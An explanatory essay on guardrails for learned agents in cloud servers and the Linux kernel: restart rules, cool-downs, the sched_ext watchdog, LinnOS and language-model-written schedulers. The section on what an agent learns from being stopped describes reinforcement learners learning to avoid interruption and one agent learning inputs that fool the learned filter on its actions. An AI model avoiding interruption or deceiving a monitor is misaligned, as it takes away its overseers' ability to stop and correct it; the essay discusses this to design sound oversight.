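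AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove during a failover. Suppose a group of machines is running at 60% of its capacity. If faulty checks remove half the machines, the rest would have to run at 120%. If the limit were one fifth of the machines, the rest would run at 75%. But if a third of the machines really are broken, the limit keeps some of them in service.

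Returning cores to customers needs no such limit because it gives them more capacity, but slowing processors does need one. If an operator dropped every server back from 2.3 to 1.5 gigahertz at once, programs limited by processor speed would run about a third slower, perhaps during a busy period. A sudden rise in triggers across many servers suggests a shared cause, such as a faulty counter, so the operator should track triggers across the fleet and alert an engineer when they jump.

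Restarting everything at once can also fail. When DynamoDB recovered, the AWS system that manages physical servers had to renew its claim to each of them. There were so many that claims timed out before the system could finish processing them, and it queued each one for another attempt. Engineers had to restrict new work and restart parts of the system, and renewing all the claims took about three hours. If one event stops learned agents on thousands of servers, the provider can spread out the restarts by extending each agent's pause by a random amount.

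### Why a good reading does not justify a restart

After a trigger, SOL halts the agent's actions until it no longer detects the unsafe behaviour. On its own, this would be a poor restart rule for the core lender, because customers' waits return to normal once they have all their cores back, even if the model is as wrong as before. SOL would then let the agent resume lending, and the waits would grow again. The metric recovers because the agent has stopped, so its recovery is weak evidence of what will happen when the agent restarts.

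The rule suits the overclocking agent much better. Its metric, α, depends on what the customer's program is doing and hardly at all on the agent, so a rise in α means the program has become active again and may benefit from a higher speed.

The memory agent is more like the core lender, because its guardrail lowers the share of slow accesses by moving data. This may explain why the guardrail once needed several minutes to end a violation. Each repair could have brought the share below the limit and let the agent act on a model that was still wrong. In general, the more strongly an agent affects a metric, the better that metric is for detecting harm and the worse it is for deciding when to restart.

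In Saxena and colleagues' example for the disk predictor, the guardrail turns the model off but has no rule for turning it on again.

Deciding whether to restart an agent requires evidence of what it would do if it were running. Phan and colleagues get this evidence by running the stopped controller in shadow mode, where it chooses actions but the system does not carry them out. For the artificial pancreas, they simulate the next ten steps and return control only if none of the chosen actions would cause another handover.

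The core lender could run a similar test without a simulator. While customers have all their cores, the agent can observe their true demand and compare it with the model's predictions. A 10-second pause contains about 400 prediction windows, and the guardrail could extend the pause if too many predictions fell below that demand. This would catch a model that is still wrong, but not a problem that appears only when cores move, such as unusually slow reassignment.

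Phan and colleagues point out that their choice of restart rule doesn't affect safety, because the decision module still checks every action before the system carries it out. An impact guardrail doesn't check actions in advance, so each failed restart exposes customers to harm for another full detection delay.

### How long the agent should stay off

The detection delay and the cool-down together determine how much harm a persistently bad agent can do. Suppose such an agent causes harm as soon as it starts, the guardrail stops it after one second, and it restarts after the core lender's 10-second cool-down. It then does harm for one second in every 11, or about 9% of the time.

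That can be enough to break a long-run target for P99 response time, which allows at most 1% of requests to be slow. If requests arrive at a steady rate and are slow only during the harm, the agent breaks the target when more than 11% of requests in the harmful seconds are slow. If all of them are slow, the harmful seconds can make up at most 1% of the time, so the agent must be off for at least 99 seconds for each second of harm.

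More generally, let *d* be the length of each harmful period, *s* the share of requests that are slow during it, *b* the share that are slow otherwise, and *q* the share that the target allows. The pause must last at least

D = d × (s − q) / (q − b)

The table gives the shortest pause for one second of harm and a 1% allowance.

| Requests slow during the harm | Pause if none are slow otherwise | Pause if 0.5% are slow otherwise |
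|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 s | 8 s |
| 11% | 10 s | 20 s |
| 20% | 19 s | 38 s |
| 100% | 99 s | 198 s |

A service that already uses half its allowance without the agent needs pauses twice as long as a service that uses none of it, and no pause is long enough for a service that already uses all of it.

A long pause wastes little if the agent really is harmful. An agent that lends three cores while it runs lends fewer than 0.3 on average over the 11-second cycle, so the provider gains almost nothing from the agent's repeated attempts. But a long pause is wasteful after a false trigger, or after a burst of demand that ended in two seconds.

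The guardrail cannot distinguish these cases at the first trigger, but the agent's behavior after a restart helps to separate them. A growing cool-down uses this behavior to set the length of each pause. The first pause might last 10 seconds, and each later pause would be twice as long as the last if the agent triggered the guardrail again soon after restarting. A persistently bad agent would then do nine seconds of harm in the first hour, compared with about 330 under a fixed 10-second pause. By the end of the sixth pause, about ten and a half minutes after the start, the agent would have been doing harm for less than 1% of the time.

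The pause also needs a maximum length, so that an agent stopped by a long but temporary problem is eventually restarted. With a maximum of one hour, a bad agent would cause harm for about 24 seconds a day.

The rule for shortening the pause needs as much care. Suppose an agent repeatedly runs harmlessly for 60 seconds, then does harm for one second before the guardrail pauses it for 10, so that it does harm about 1.4% of the time. If the guardrail returned to the shortest pause after any 60 seconds of good behaviour, the pauses would never grow. It is safer to require a much longer period of good behaviour, such as an hour, and then halve the pause instead of resetting it.

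The agent can also restart at a smaller scale. A core lender might lend one core for a minute before lending more. This reduces the harm from a failed restart, although an agent that does no harm with one core may still do harm with four. Late in the outage, AWS's engineers similarly relaxed their limits on new requests gradually, over nearly two and a half hours.

### Separate limits and locking the agent out

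If the same limit stops and restarts an agent, a reading that hovers around it can switch the agent on and off repeatedly. The usual remedy is a stricter condition for restarting. When Phan and colleagues' rover is moving at top speed, it hands over to its backup if an obstacle is closer than 0.41 metres. The backup returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover can cover in five time steps at top speed. The exact margin made little difference in the team's experiments.

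*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) similarly requires the system to be both safe and stable before the complex controller takes over again. Two limits would also work for α, so that the guardrail could, for example, stop overclocking when α falls below 0.2 and allow it again only above 0.3. Two limits would not help much with waiting times, because waits fall far below any reasonable limit once the cores are returned.

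After enough failed restarts, the provider should stop trying until a person has looked at the problem. The original Simplex architecture disabled the complex controller after an unsafe command until somebody manually re-enabled it. Similarly, AWS disabled its faulty address automation worldwide after its outage, and plans to fix the error and add protections before turning it on again. In SOL, operators and developers can agree on further signs of trouble, such as frequent stalling, that should lead to the agent's complete removal through CleanUp.

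Reviewing lockouts takes a lot of work at scale. If one agent in a thousand locks itself out each day, a provider running one agent on each of a million servers has a thousand cases to review daily. Engineers would need to group them by cause, such as a shared hardware type or agent version, and make one decision for each group.

### What an agent learns from being stopped

A mitigation also changes the data a learning agent learns from. The core-lending agent benefits because Wang, Arya and colleagues let its model keep learning during the pause, when customers' true demand is visible.

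The overclocking agent is worse off because its guardrail holds the processors at normal speed, which prevents the agent from collecting evidence about how the program would run at higher speeds. The check on the agent's model interferes less with learning, because the agent still occasionally tries a random speed while that check is failing.

Another problem is that a reinforcement learning agent may treat the interruption as part of its task. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it does, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside is worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work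 more important.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if no further interruption occurred. Whether a learner has this property depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Two standard methods both start with the immediate reward and add the discounted value of what comes next:

- Q-learning adds the value of the best next action.
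- Sarsa adds the value of the next action that the agent actually takes.

Suppose an action earns 1 and leads to a state where the best next action is worth 2. The guardrail interrupts in that state half the time and forces an action worth 0. If future value counts half as much as immediate reward, Q-learning values the first action at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Sarsa averages this with the value when the guardrail interrupts, 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, and gets 1.5. If a second action is worth 1.8 and never leads to an interruption, an agent trained with Q-learning learns to choose the first action, while one trained with Sarsa learns to choose the second.

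Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change to its update rule, which must use an action drawn from the agent's own policy even when an interruption forced a different one.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) attributed this difference to whether a method is off-policy or on-policy. Off-policy methods such as Q-learning can learn about the best behaviour while following another, whereas on-policy methods such as Sarsa learn about the behaviour they follow. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this distinction does not predict how a learner responds to interruption. One on-policy version of Sarsa ends up ignoring interruptions, just as Q-learning does. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep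 those that earn the most, learn to avoid interruptions that reduce their reward.

A learner can avoid interruption by moving to situations where it is less likely, or by choosing actions that don't trigger it. Those actions could be less harmful, or they could deceive the monitor. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the learned filter on its actions.

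SOL's overclocking agent uses Q-learning, so Orseau and Armstrong's result is encouraging for it, but it doesn't fully apply. Their proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. An interruption that always takes effect in some situations can prevent this, so they allow interruptions to fail occasionally, but less and less often over time. Few providers would want a guardrail that sometimes failed to act on a trigger.

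The core lender's model cannot learn to avoid being stopped, because it predicts demand one window ahead and does not optimize for future rewards. However, it can still make bad predictions if its data is misleading.

Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance an inverted pendulum and compared two ways of handling an unsafe action. In the first, the backup's action replaced the unsafe one, and the controller learned from the replacement. In the second, the controller learned from its own action, which received a large penalty. After a million training steps, they tested each controller from 1,000 starting positions. The controllers trained with penalties never chose an unsafe action. Those trained on replacements chose one in every test, because they had never learned what was wrong with their own choices.

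The penalties also helped after a handover. While the backup was driving, Phan and colleagues retrained the rover's learned controller by simulating what that controller's choices would have led to. The number of test runs with an unsafe action fell from 100 in 1,000 to 8. Three million more samples of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on situations the rover had encountered.

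A penalty teaches the agent to avoid handovers, which seems to conflict with Orseau and Armstrong's aim, but the two papers make different assumptions. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward already describes the task correctly, so learning from interruptions distorts that description. In Phan and colleagues' system, a handover occurs when a calculation shows that the agent's action would have been unsafe, so the handover gives the agent correct information about its mistake.

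Other programs can also trigger an impact guardrail, so a trigger is a less reliable sign that the agent caused harm. An agent penalized for every trigger might learn to do nothing on busy servers. It would be better to estimate how much of the measured harm the agent caused and include that amount in the reward, rather than the trigger itself.

The agent's records should also pair each result with the action that produced it. If the model chooses 2.3 gigahertz and the guardrail imposes 1.5, recording the result under 2.3 would teach the model that overclocking saves power. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted periods can also bias what the agent learns, so deleting all the data from around a trigger is not a safe alternative.

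### Guardrails that set each other off

Several guardrails on one server can interfere with each other even if each is well designed. Saxena and colleagues warn that preventing one violation may cause another, so that the system alternates between the two. A core lender and a guardrail on the server's power use could do this:

1. Batch work on the borrowed cores pushes power use over its limit, and the power guardrail slows the processors.
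2. The customers' work takes longer on slower processors and occupies more cores, so waits for a core increase.
3. The core lender's guardrail returns the borrowed cores, and the batch work nearly stops.
4. Power use falls, and the power guardrail restores the processors' speed.
5. Ten seconds later, lending resumes, and power use rises again.

Both guardrails act on accurate readings, and each mitigation succeeds by its own measure, but customers still have slow processors and long waits in every cycle. An engineer who looked only at the core lender's records would probably blame the lender's model.

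Saxena and colleagues leave this problem open. One solution is to rank the mitigations so that the server first takes the one that affects customers least. Here it would stop the batch work before slowing any processor, which would break the cycle at the first step. The guardrails could also share a record of recent triggers and treat several within a minute as one incident, with a single, growing cool-down for all the agents involved. The agents should then restart one at a time, with enough time between them for the slowest guardrail to respond, so that if the trouble returns, the engineer knows which restart brought it back.

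## Where the guardrail runs and what keeps it running

A guardrail can stop an agent only while the guardrail is working. Like any program, it can crash, stall or read out-of-date measurements, and the likelihood of these failures depends on where it runs.

In SOL, the agent's developer writes the guardrail as two functions, and it runs inside the agent's process. The developer knows which harm to look for, so the check can suit the agent closely. But a crash stops both the agent and the guardrail. If the core lender crashes with four cores on loan, they stay on loan until an operator or another program calls CleanUp. Because the developer also writes the agent, a mistaken belief about the server can end up in both the agent and the guardrail.

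Alternatively, the platform (the operating system or hypervisor) can run the guardrail. It then keeps running if the agent crashes, and a team that builds its agent carelessly can't leave the guardrail out.

### Guardrails in the operating system

Saxena and colleagues propose such a design for the kernel, the core of an operating system. A kernel developer writes a property and one or more actions. The property states a rule that must hold and when to check it. Each action is one of the four described earlier, such as replacing the learned policy. Software compiles this short specification into a monitor that runs inside the kernel, as a kernel module or an eBPF program. (eBPF is a way to load small programs into a running Linux kernel after a verifier has checked that they use memory safely and come to an end.)

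The proposal covers six types of property.

| Property | Stage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs resemble the training data | Input | The range and quartiles of each input still match those in training |
| Similar inputs give similar outputs | Output | Small measurement errors don't change how fast a network controller sends data |
| Outputs are legal | Output | A memory allocator never hands out more memory than is free |
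| Decisions are good enough | Behaviour | A cache policy gets more hits than random replacement would |
| Decisions are worth their cost | Behaviour | Running the model takes less time than its decisions save |
| The system stays fair and live | Behaviour | Delays for tasks waiting for a processor stay within bounds |

The timing of a check should depend on the property being checked. A monitor has to catch an illegal output before it takes effect, so it must check every output. Whether a model saves more time than it uses can be judged only over many decisions. If a model takes 5 µs per storage request and saves 1 millisecond on one request in 100, it saves 10 µs per request on average and is worth running. If it helps on only three requests in 1,000, it saves an average of 3 µs and slows the system down, even if every prediction is correct.

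Saxena and colleagues object that SOL checks each agent separately and leaves developers a lot of code to write. This design addresses both objections. Suppose a memory agent and a file-prefetching agent together make page faults slow. (A page fault occurs when a program touches memory that the system has not yet made ready.) Under SOL, each developer would write a separate check, and both agents might stop when stopping one would have been enough. In the proposed framework, one rule can require page faults to take less than 2 milliseconds on average over every 10 seconds. The kernel code that handles page faults saves its measurements in a shared store, where the monitor reads them.

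A shared rule still doesn't identify which agent is at fault, so somebody has to decide in advance which one to stop. The framework also leaves open how to change a guardrail without restarting the kernel and how to avoid checking a rule when nothing relevant has changed.

### The storage predictor

Saxena and colleagues tried the idea on LinnOS, a learned model that predicts whether a solid-state disk will answer a request quickly or slowly. If the model predicts a slow answer, the system withdraws the request and sends it to another disk that holds a copy of the data. Once a second, the guardrail checks the share of false submits, which are requests that the model expected to be fast but that turned out slow. If the share exceeds 5%, the guardrail disables the model and returns to the default behaviour. In the published trace, average response times were lower after this switch than when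 LinnOS ran without the guardrail.

The false-submit rate is a model-side check, but it is closer to harm than most measures of accuracy because each false submit is a request that somebody waited for. However, it does not measure how long they waited. If a fast answer takes 100 µs and a slow one takes 200 µs, a 5% false-submit rate raises the average wait by 5%. If a slow answer takes 5 ms, the same rate makes the average wait about three and a half times as long.

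The rate also doesn't count the opposite mistake, predicting a slow answer for a request that would have been fast. A model that predicted a slow answer for every request would never make a false submit, so the guardrail would leave it running while it pointlessly redirected all the traffic.

An impact metric would be the response time of all storage requests, including the time spent running the model and redirecting requests. In slides on the same work, Saxena and colleagues suggest checking every 10 seconds that a model performs better than the default. That requires a current measurement of the default's performance, which the system could get by handling a random 1% of requests without the model. At 10,000 requests a second, this gives 1,000 requests per check. Only about ten of them would be slower than the P99 latency, so comparing averages would give much steadier results than comparing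 tail latency.

The slides also show that LinnOS's own code must calculate the false-submit rate, save it in the shared store, and check a setting there before using the model. The monitor runs in the kernel, but it depends on LinnOS both to supply its readings and to check the setting that turns the model off. If a fault stopped LinnOS from updating the rate, the last value would stay in the store. If that value were 2%, the guardrail would read 2% every second and never trigger, however slow the disks became.

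### Linux's watchdog for replaceable schedulers

Linux has a guardrail that depends much less on the software it guards. Its sched_ext framework, part of the kernel since version 6.12, lets an administrator replace the scheduler with an eBPF program, which may be handwritten, learned or generated by a language model. The eBPF verifier can establish that the program is safe to run, but not that it will give every task CPU time.

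Vernet (2022), in *sched_ext*, added a watchdog to the framework while it was still a proposal, because failing to run tasks was the most common and serious way for such a scheduler to misbehave. It works as follows:

1. The kernel records the time at which each task becomes ready to run, and clears the record when the task gets a core.
2. A periodic scan goes through the tasks that are waiting.
3. If any task has waited longer than the limit, the kernel ejects the scheduler and its default scheduler takes over all the tasks.

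The metric is the longest wait of any single task, including waits that haven't finished, so one starved task shows up even when the average wait is low. The scan adds little overhead because it runs rarely and looks only at waiting tasks.

The scan runs at intervals of half the limit, so it detects a starved task after the task has waited between 1 and 1.5 times the limit. In Vernet's example, the limit is 5 seconds, and the log shows an ejection after one task had waited 6.478 seconds. Scheduler authors can choose the limit, but the kernel rejects values above 30 seconds, which is also the default. With the default, a starved task can wait up to 45 seconds before it is detected.

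The original code also mistakenly gave the half-limit in milliseconds to a timer function that counts in ticks of the kernel's clock. The two units are equal on a kernel with 1,000 ticks a second, but on one with 250, a 5-second limit would have put the scans 10 seconds apart. The check described below, which makes sure that scans are still happening, would then have ejected a healthy scheduler after 5 seconds. Later versions store the limit in ticks.

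The kernel now allows several of these schedulers at once, each managing a group of tasks. Heo (2025), in *sched_ext*, gave each scheduler its own limit but kept a single timer, which triggers a scan at intervals of half the shortest limit. If one scheduler has a limit of 30 seconds and another has a limit of 5, the scan runs every 2.5 seconds. It then detects the first scheduler's stalls within 32.5 seconds instead of 45, and the second's within 7.5, as before. Heo posted the change again in March 2026, and the stable source file by Heo and Vernet (2022) contained the shared timer by September.

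According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class*, an administrator can also eject a scheduler with a key combination, much as an operator can call CleanUp in SOL. The kernel keeps diagnostic counters and prints debugging information after an error.

### What the watchdog misses

A scheduler can perform very badly without making a task wait 30 seconds, the watchdog's limit. That limit is 600,000 times the 50 µs that the core lender's guardrail allows. If a search passes through 20 tasks in turn and each waits 50 ms for a core, the search takes at least a second, but the watchdog does not trigger.

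Short turns also hide starvation, because the waiting time resets to zero whenever a task runs. A task that gets 5 milliseconds of processor time every 29 seconds uses less than 0.02% of a core but never reaches the limit.

A shorter limit would help with long waits. With a scan every 50 milliseconds, the kernel could enforce Saxena and colleagues' 100-millisecond limit within 150 milliseconds. But the scheduler's author sets the limit, and the kernel only imposes a maximum. An author who wants to avoid ejections has an incentive to leave it at 30 seconds. A provider that loads other people's schedulers would have to set a stricter maximum itself.

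The watchdog can also eject a scheduler that isn't at fault. Linux gives real-time tasks priority over tasks under sched_ext, so a real-time task that never pauses can keep sched_ext tasks off its core. Righi, in *sched_ext*, dealt with this by reserving some processor time for sched_ext tasks. Linux already had a similar reservation for tasks under its default scheduler. In Righi's test, that existing reservation gave one default-scheduler task 0.25 seconds out of 5, while a real-time task took the rest.

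### When the watchdog gets stuck

The scan relies on ordinary kernel threads, which a replacement scheduler normally schedules along with everything else once it takes over. A scheduler bad enough to need ejecting may therefore also starve the watchdog.

Vernet's patch covers this case with the timer tick, a regular interrupt that makes a core run a short piece of kernel code whatever the scheduler has decided. On each tick, the kernel ejects the scheduler if the last scan began longer ago than the limit. This check doesn't examine any tasks, so very little can go wrong with it.

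This backup is slower than the scan. If a task has waited just under 30 seconds at one scan and the next scan never comes, the tick acts 30 seconds after the last scan, when the task has waited nearly a minute. Heo's 2025 change leaves another gap when there are several schedulers, because the tick uses only the main scheduler's limit. A secondary scheduler with a limit of 5 seconds could starve a task for up to 35 seconds if the scan got stuck.

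The tick can also fail. On a large machine, a scheduler might put thousands of tasks, each restricted to certain cores, in one queue. The cores then compete for the queue's lock, and the contention can become so severe that a core stops responding even to interrupts. Linux developers call this a hard lockup, and Heo, in *sched_ext*, notes that it can be the first sign of trouble. The kernel already had a detector for hard lockups, but its only response was to crash the machine. Heo changed it to eject the scheduler first. If that fails, the detector crashes the machine one checking period later, a delay he considers acceptable.

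Other detectors have since gained the same response. The Linux kernel's change log shows that developers connected the soft-lockup detector, which catches cores that stay too long in kernel code without switching tasks, in November 2024. In June 2025, they added the detector for stalls in RCU, the mechanism that tells the kernel when it can safely free old data. The first watchdog needed so many additions that there is good reason to expect a new guardrail will too.

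The fallback, which is meant to rescue an overloaded machine, had the same kind of bottleneck as the schedulers it replaced. While the kernel loads or removes a scheduler, it uses a simple bypass mode that takes tasks in order. This mode originally put every task in one queue shared by all the cores. The Linux kernel's *History log of /linux/kernel/sched/ext.c* records a September 2024 fix for the trouble this caused on machines with several processor chips. Heo (2025) explains in the code that the cores could keep competing for the queue without getting any work done. The developers split the queue by region of the machine, and the more recent source file has a separate bypass queue for every core.

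### Schedulers written by language models

Language models have made replacement schedulers much easier to produce, so more of them will come from people who could not have written one themselves. In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) first gave a coding agent an empty folder and asked for a basic scheduler. One attempt in three succeeded. It took 33 minutes and cost $6, and on some workloads the resulting scheduler was slower than Linux's default. The agent also needed full administrator rights and could have crashed the machine while testing.

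Their system, SchedCP, gives agents a set of tools instead of those rights. A new scheduler must pass three checks:

1. The kernel's own verifier checks memory safety and termination.
2. A further analysis of the code looks for starvation and unfairness.
3. A small virtual machine runs the scheduler to test its correctness and speed.

A scheduler that passes then gets a limited trial in the real system, where circuit breakers restore the old scheduler if performance gets worse. These breakers are an impact guardrail, and they catch schedulers that are slow but never stall, which sched_ext's watchdog misses.

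Agents using SchedCP made a Linux kernel compilation 1.79 times as fast as under the default scheduler and improved P99 latency in a scheduling benchmark by a factor of 2.11, in both cases by choosing and configuring schedulers that people had written. For a set of batch jobs, the agents wrote a new scheduler that cut average latency by 20%. Their first choice for the scheduling benchmark performed poorly, and they needed three rounds of measurement to find a better one. A watchdog for stalled tasks would have let that first choice run indefinitely. Zheng and colleagues don't test the circuit breakers in their experiments or specify a limit or a window for them.

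*MorphSched* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a complete scheduler for each combination of machine, main program and competing program. Across 120 combinations, the generated schedulers improved the main program's performance by 26.5% on average, and by up to 87.3%. Performance here means P99 latency for three services and throughput for a processor benchmark. Every combination improved on this measure, but average latency got worse, by up to 8.7%, in nine of the 90 combinations that involved a service.

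An easy way for the model to reach its target is to starve everything else. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a scheduler may eventually set off the sched_ext watchdog, but they don't wait for that. They measure how much work the competing program does under the default scheduler, *T₀*, and under the new one, *T*, and calculate a shortfall:

V = max(0, (ρT₀ − T)/T₀)

ρ is the minimum share of its normal work that the competing program must complete. A scheduler passes only if the competing program has no shortfall below ρ and the main program meets its target. With ρ at 0.85, a scheduler that cut the competing program to 60% of its normal work would have a shortfall of 0.25 and fail, even if no task had waited close to 30 seconds.

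In one test, the Redis data store ran beside a program that kept the processors busy. The accepted scheduler reduced Redis's P99 latency from 14.1 to 10.9 milliseconds, and the competing program kept 89.2% of its throughput. In a sample of 69 attempts, 12 failed to compile or pass the verifier. The other 57 were safe enough to run, but more than half of them missed their performance targets (33 missed and 24 passed).

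All these tests come before deployment. The Redis scheduler identifies both programs by name, so the evidence that it treats background work fairly applies only to that one competing program. If other programs replace it later, or the load changes, only the kernel's watchdogs still provide a check. Zhang and colleagues say that production use would need longer stress tests, stronger code analysis and guardrails specific to each deployment.

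### Rules for keeping a guardrail running

The guardrail should run in a separate loop, outside the agent's process, and something simpler should check that the loop is still running. SOL already runs learning and acting in separate loops, and the guardrail needs to be independent of both. For example, a guardrail that checks waiting times every half-second can record the time of each check, and the platform can return the cores itself when the latest record is more than 1.5 seconds old. The outer check should do as little as possible, as in Linux, which compares two times on its timer tick.

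The guardrail also needs reserved resources, because it matters most on an overloaded server. Its share of processor time must come often enough to be useful. A 5% reservation delivered as a quarter of a second every five seconds would be useless to a guardrail with half-second windows. The mitigation needs its own reserve, such as the free space in fast memory that the memory agent's guardrail uses. It should also avoid any lock or queue that the agent could block.

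The platform should take the measurements and control the off switch. The sched_ext watchdog meets this rule well because the kernel records the waiting times and can eject the scheduler without relying on the scheduler itself. The LinnOS guardrail doesn't meet it, but would if the storage layer timed every request itself and could send requests down the default path without going through LinnOS. A platform can't measure everything, though. Only the agent's developer may know that high-speed processors are doing no useful work, so it makes sense for the platform to run the checks and the developer to specify what any extra checks should measure.

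Finally, the designer has to decide what the guardrail does when readings stop. Each reading should carry a timestamp so that the guardrail doesn't mistake an old value for a healthy one. It shouldn't treat an empty window as healthy either, since a starved virtual processor may not have completed a single wait.

For an agent that lends cores, the guardrail should treat missing readings as a trigger, because returning the cores does little harm. Linux does the same when its scan stops. This rule would be dangerous for a guardrail whose mitigation removes capacity, as it was in the AWS outage, when health checks ran late. If such a guardrail loses its readings, it should leave the machines running, stop the agent from making further changes, and call an engineer.

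## Why impact metrics lag and what earlier checks add

A guardrail that relies on an impact metric acts late even if it never crashes or stalls, because the metric changes only after harm has begun. Checks on the agent's data, model and proposed actions can act sooner. But they sometimes restrain an agent that is doing no harm, and they miss harm that arises outside the part they examine.

### How one failure unfolds

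Suppose a search service needs seven cores but currently has three. The core-lending agent measures three busy cores and records a demand of three. If its model learns from enough readings like this, it will underestimate demand, and the agent will lend cores that the service is about to need.

| Stage | What happens | What can act |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | The agent records a demand of three when the true demand is seven | A data check discards the reading |
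| Bad model | The model learns to predict too little demand | An accuracy check replaces its predictions with cautious ones |
| Bad action | The agent lends cores that the service is about to need | An expiry time blocks old predictions, and a check on proposed actions can block harmful ones |
| Visible harm | Virtual processors wait for cores, and searches slow down | The short-term safeguard returns some cores |
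| Trigger | Two windows in a row contain too many long waits | The guardrail returns every core |
| Recovery | The service works through the delayed searches | The cool-down keeps the agent from lending again too soon |

Part of the guardrail's delay is the time it needs to collect enough samples. Queues make matters worse, because response times barely change until a service is close to its capacity. In a simple queueing model, a service that can handle *µ* requests a second and receives *λ* has a P99 response time of

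P99 = ln(100) / (µ − λ) ≈ 4.6 / (µ − λ)

With the service's capacity at 1,000 requests a second, P99 latency is 9 milliseconds at 500 requests a second, 46 at 900, 100 at about 954, and 460 at 990. A guardrail with a 100-millisecond limit would therefore not trigger until the service was 95% loaded, and a further 4% increase in load would raise P99 latency almost fivefold.

Saxena, Vipat and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Performance Robustness for Microservices*, measured the same pattern in applications built from many small services. In a social-network benchmark, increasing the load from 500 to 600 requests a second raised P99 from 77 to 130 milliseconds, and increasing it from 700 to 800 raised P99 tenfold.

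In one test, Autothrottle, a learned autoscaler that adjusts how much processor time each service gets, ran on a hotel-booking benchmark with an hour of traffic based on recordings from Alibaba. The traffic changed at minute 32. Autothrottle detected the problem at minute 36, once enough requests had missed the 100-millisecond response-time target, and added capacity at minute 38. By then a queue had formed, and requests kept missing the target until traffic fell. Autothrottle is an agent, not a guardrail, but a guardrail that used the same response times would face the same delay.

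A queue also prolongs the harm after the mitigation. If a service with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second receives 1,100 a second for six minutes, 36,000 requests are waiting at the end. Raising the capacity to 1,200 shrinks the queue by 100 requests a second, so recovery takes another six minutes.

### The rules SOL's agents use

Wang, Berger and colleagues chose these rules for SOL's three demonstration agents:

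| | Overclocking | Core lending | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to reject | Instruction rates below zero or above the processor's maximum | Impossible values, and readings from periods when customers used every core they had | Scans for which the driver reports an error |
| Sign of a bad model | Overclocking has earned too little extra reward over the last 10 seconds | Predictions too often leave customers without an idle core | The chosen scanning rates miss more than 25% of accesses in a sample |
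| Cautious default | Normal speed | Lend fewer cores | Move only the least-used 5% of blocks to slow memory |
| Longest wait for a fresh prediction | 5 seconds, then normal speed | 100 milliseconds, then return all cores | No special action; data stays where it is |

A range check is easy to write but catches only impossible values. If a core runs at 2.3 gigahertz and can complete at most four instructions per clock cycle, any reading above 9.2 billion instructions a second must be wrong. But the check would miss a faulty counter that shows three billion when the true rate is one billion.

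An accuracy check needs something to compare the prediction with. The core lender can usually measure the true peak within 25 milliseconds, but not when customers run out of cores, which is when it matters most. Its check instead counts how often customers run out, which doesn't require knowing how many cores they wanted.

While overclocking, the agent cannot observe how the program would have run at normal speed, so it compares the reward it received with the reward it would expect at normal speed. If the average difference over ten one-second learning periods falls below a threshold, the agent returns to normal speed, except for occasional random trials.

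The memory agent accepts some overhead to get a more reliable comparison. The hardware keeps a bit for each page of memory and sets it when a program touches the page. The agent reads and clears these bits to find busy pages, but clearing them slows the program slightly. Its model therefore learns how rarely the agent can scan each 2-megabyte block, with intervals from 300 milliseconds to 9.6 seconds.

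Rare scans lose information because a bit records whether a program touched the page, not how often. Over 9.6 seconds, a page touched every 100 milliseconds scores 32 at the fastest scanning rate but 1 at the slowest, the same score as a page touched only once in that time. A model that scans too rarely can therefore classify a busy block as quiet and move it to slow memory. To detect this, the agent scans a random 10% of blocks at the fastest rate and estimates how many accesses the model's chosen rates would have missed.

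Normally, the memory agent keeps in fast memory the smallest set of blocks that accounts for 80% of accesses. If the accuracy check fails, the agent converts all its scans to the slowest rate so that the counts are comparable, and keeps the busiest 95% of blocks in fast memory. This still saves some memory, but less than usual. The core lender's default also allows some lending. Because these defaults are milder than stopping the agent, an accuracy check can tolerate more false alarms than a guardrail can.

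### Breaking the agents on purpose

Wang, Berger and colleagues tested the checks by injecting faults into agents on a single 52-core server. They compared each agent's behaviour with and without the relevant check.

| Agent and workload | Fault | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overclocking, a batch of work every 100 seconds | 5% of instruction readings out of range | 17% lower performance | No loss |
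| Overclocking, a program limited by disk speed | Model always picks the highest speed | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| Overclocking, a batch of work every 100 seconds | Model stalls for 30 seconds as a batch ends | 36% more power | 3% more power |
| Core lending, image recognition and translation | Model learns from periods when customers had no idle core | P99 up by as much as 40% | P99 up by well under 10% |
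| Core lending, image recognition and translation | Agent stalls for 1 second as demand rises | P99 up by as much as 30% | Increase up to three times smaller |

In the first test, one bad reading in twenty was enough to spoil the learned policy. Discarding the bad readings left plenty of good ones to learn from. If many more readings were bad, discarding them would eventually leave the model with too little data to make any prediction, and the agent would return to normal speed when its five-second wait ran out.

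The paper's most striking result, the drop from 268% to 18%, came from the accuracy check. The introduction credits SOL's safeguards in general, but the experiment compared the broken agent with and without this check, so it doesn't show what the end-to-end guardrail would have achieved. The guardrail measures how busy the processor has been over the past 100 seconds, whereas the accuracy check needs only ten seconds of poor rewards.

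The team tested the overclocking guardrail on a workload with long idle phases. The guardrail switched overclocking off during these phases and allowed it again soon after activity resumed. This saved power, but the agent's model had not failed.

In the fourth test, the core usage readings were accurate but understated demand because cores had run short. The same agents also ran with a model that consistently underestimated demand, and the accuracy check reduced the model's effect on response times by up to a factor of four.

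The stalls tested SOL's separate loops for learning and acting. In a version that waited for its model, the overclocking agent kept an idle processor at high speed for 30 seconds, and the core-lending agent could not return cores as demand rose. SOL's version took the safe action when its time limit for waiting expired, even though it had no better information.

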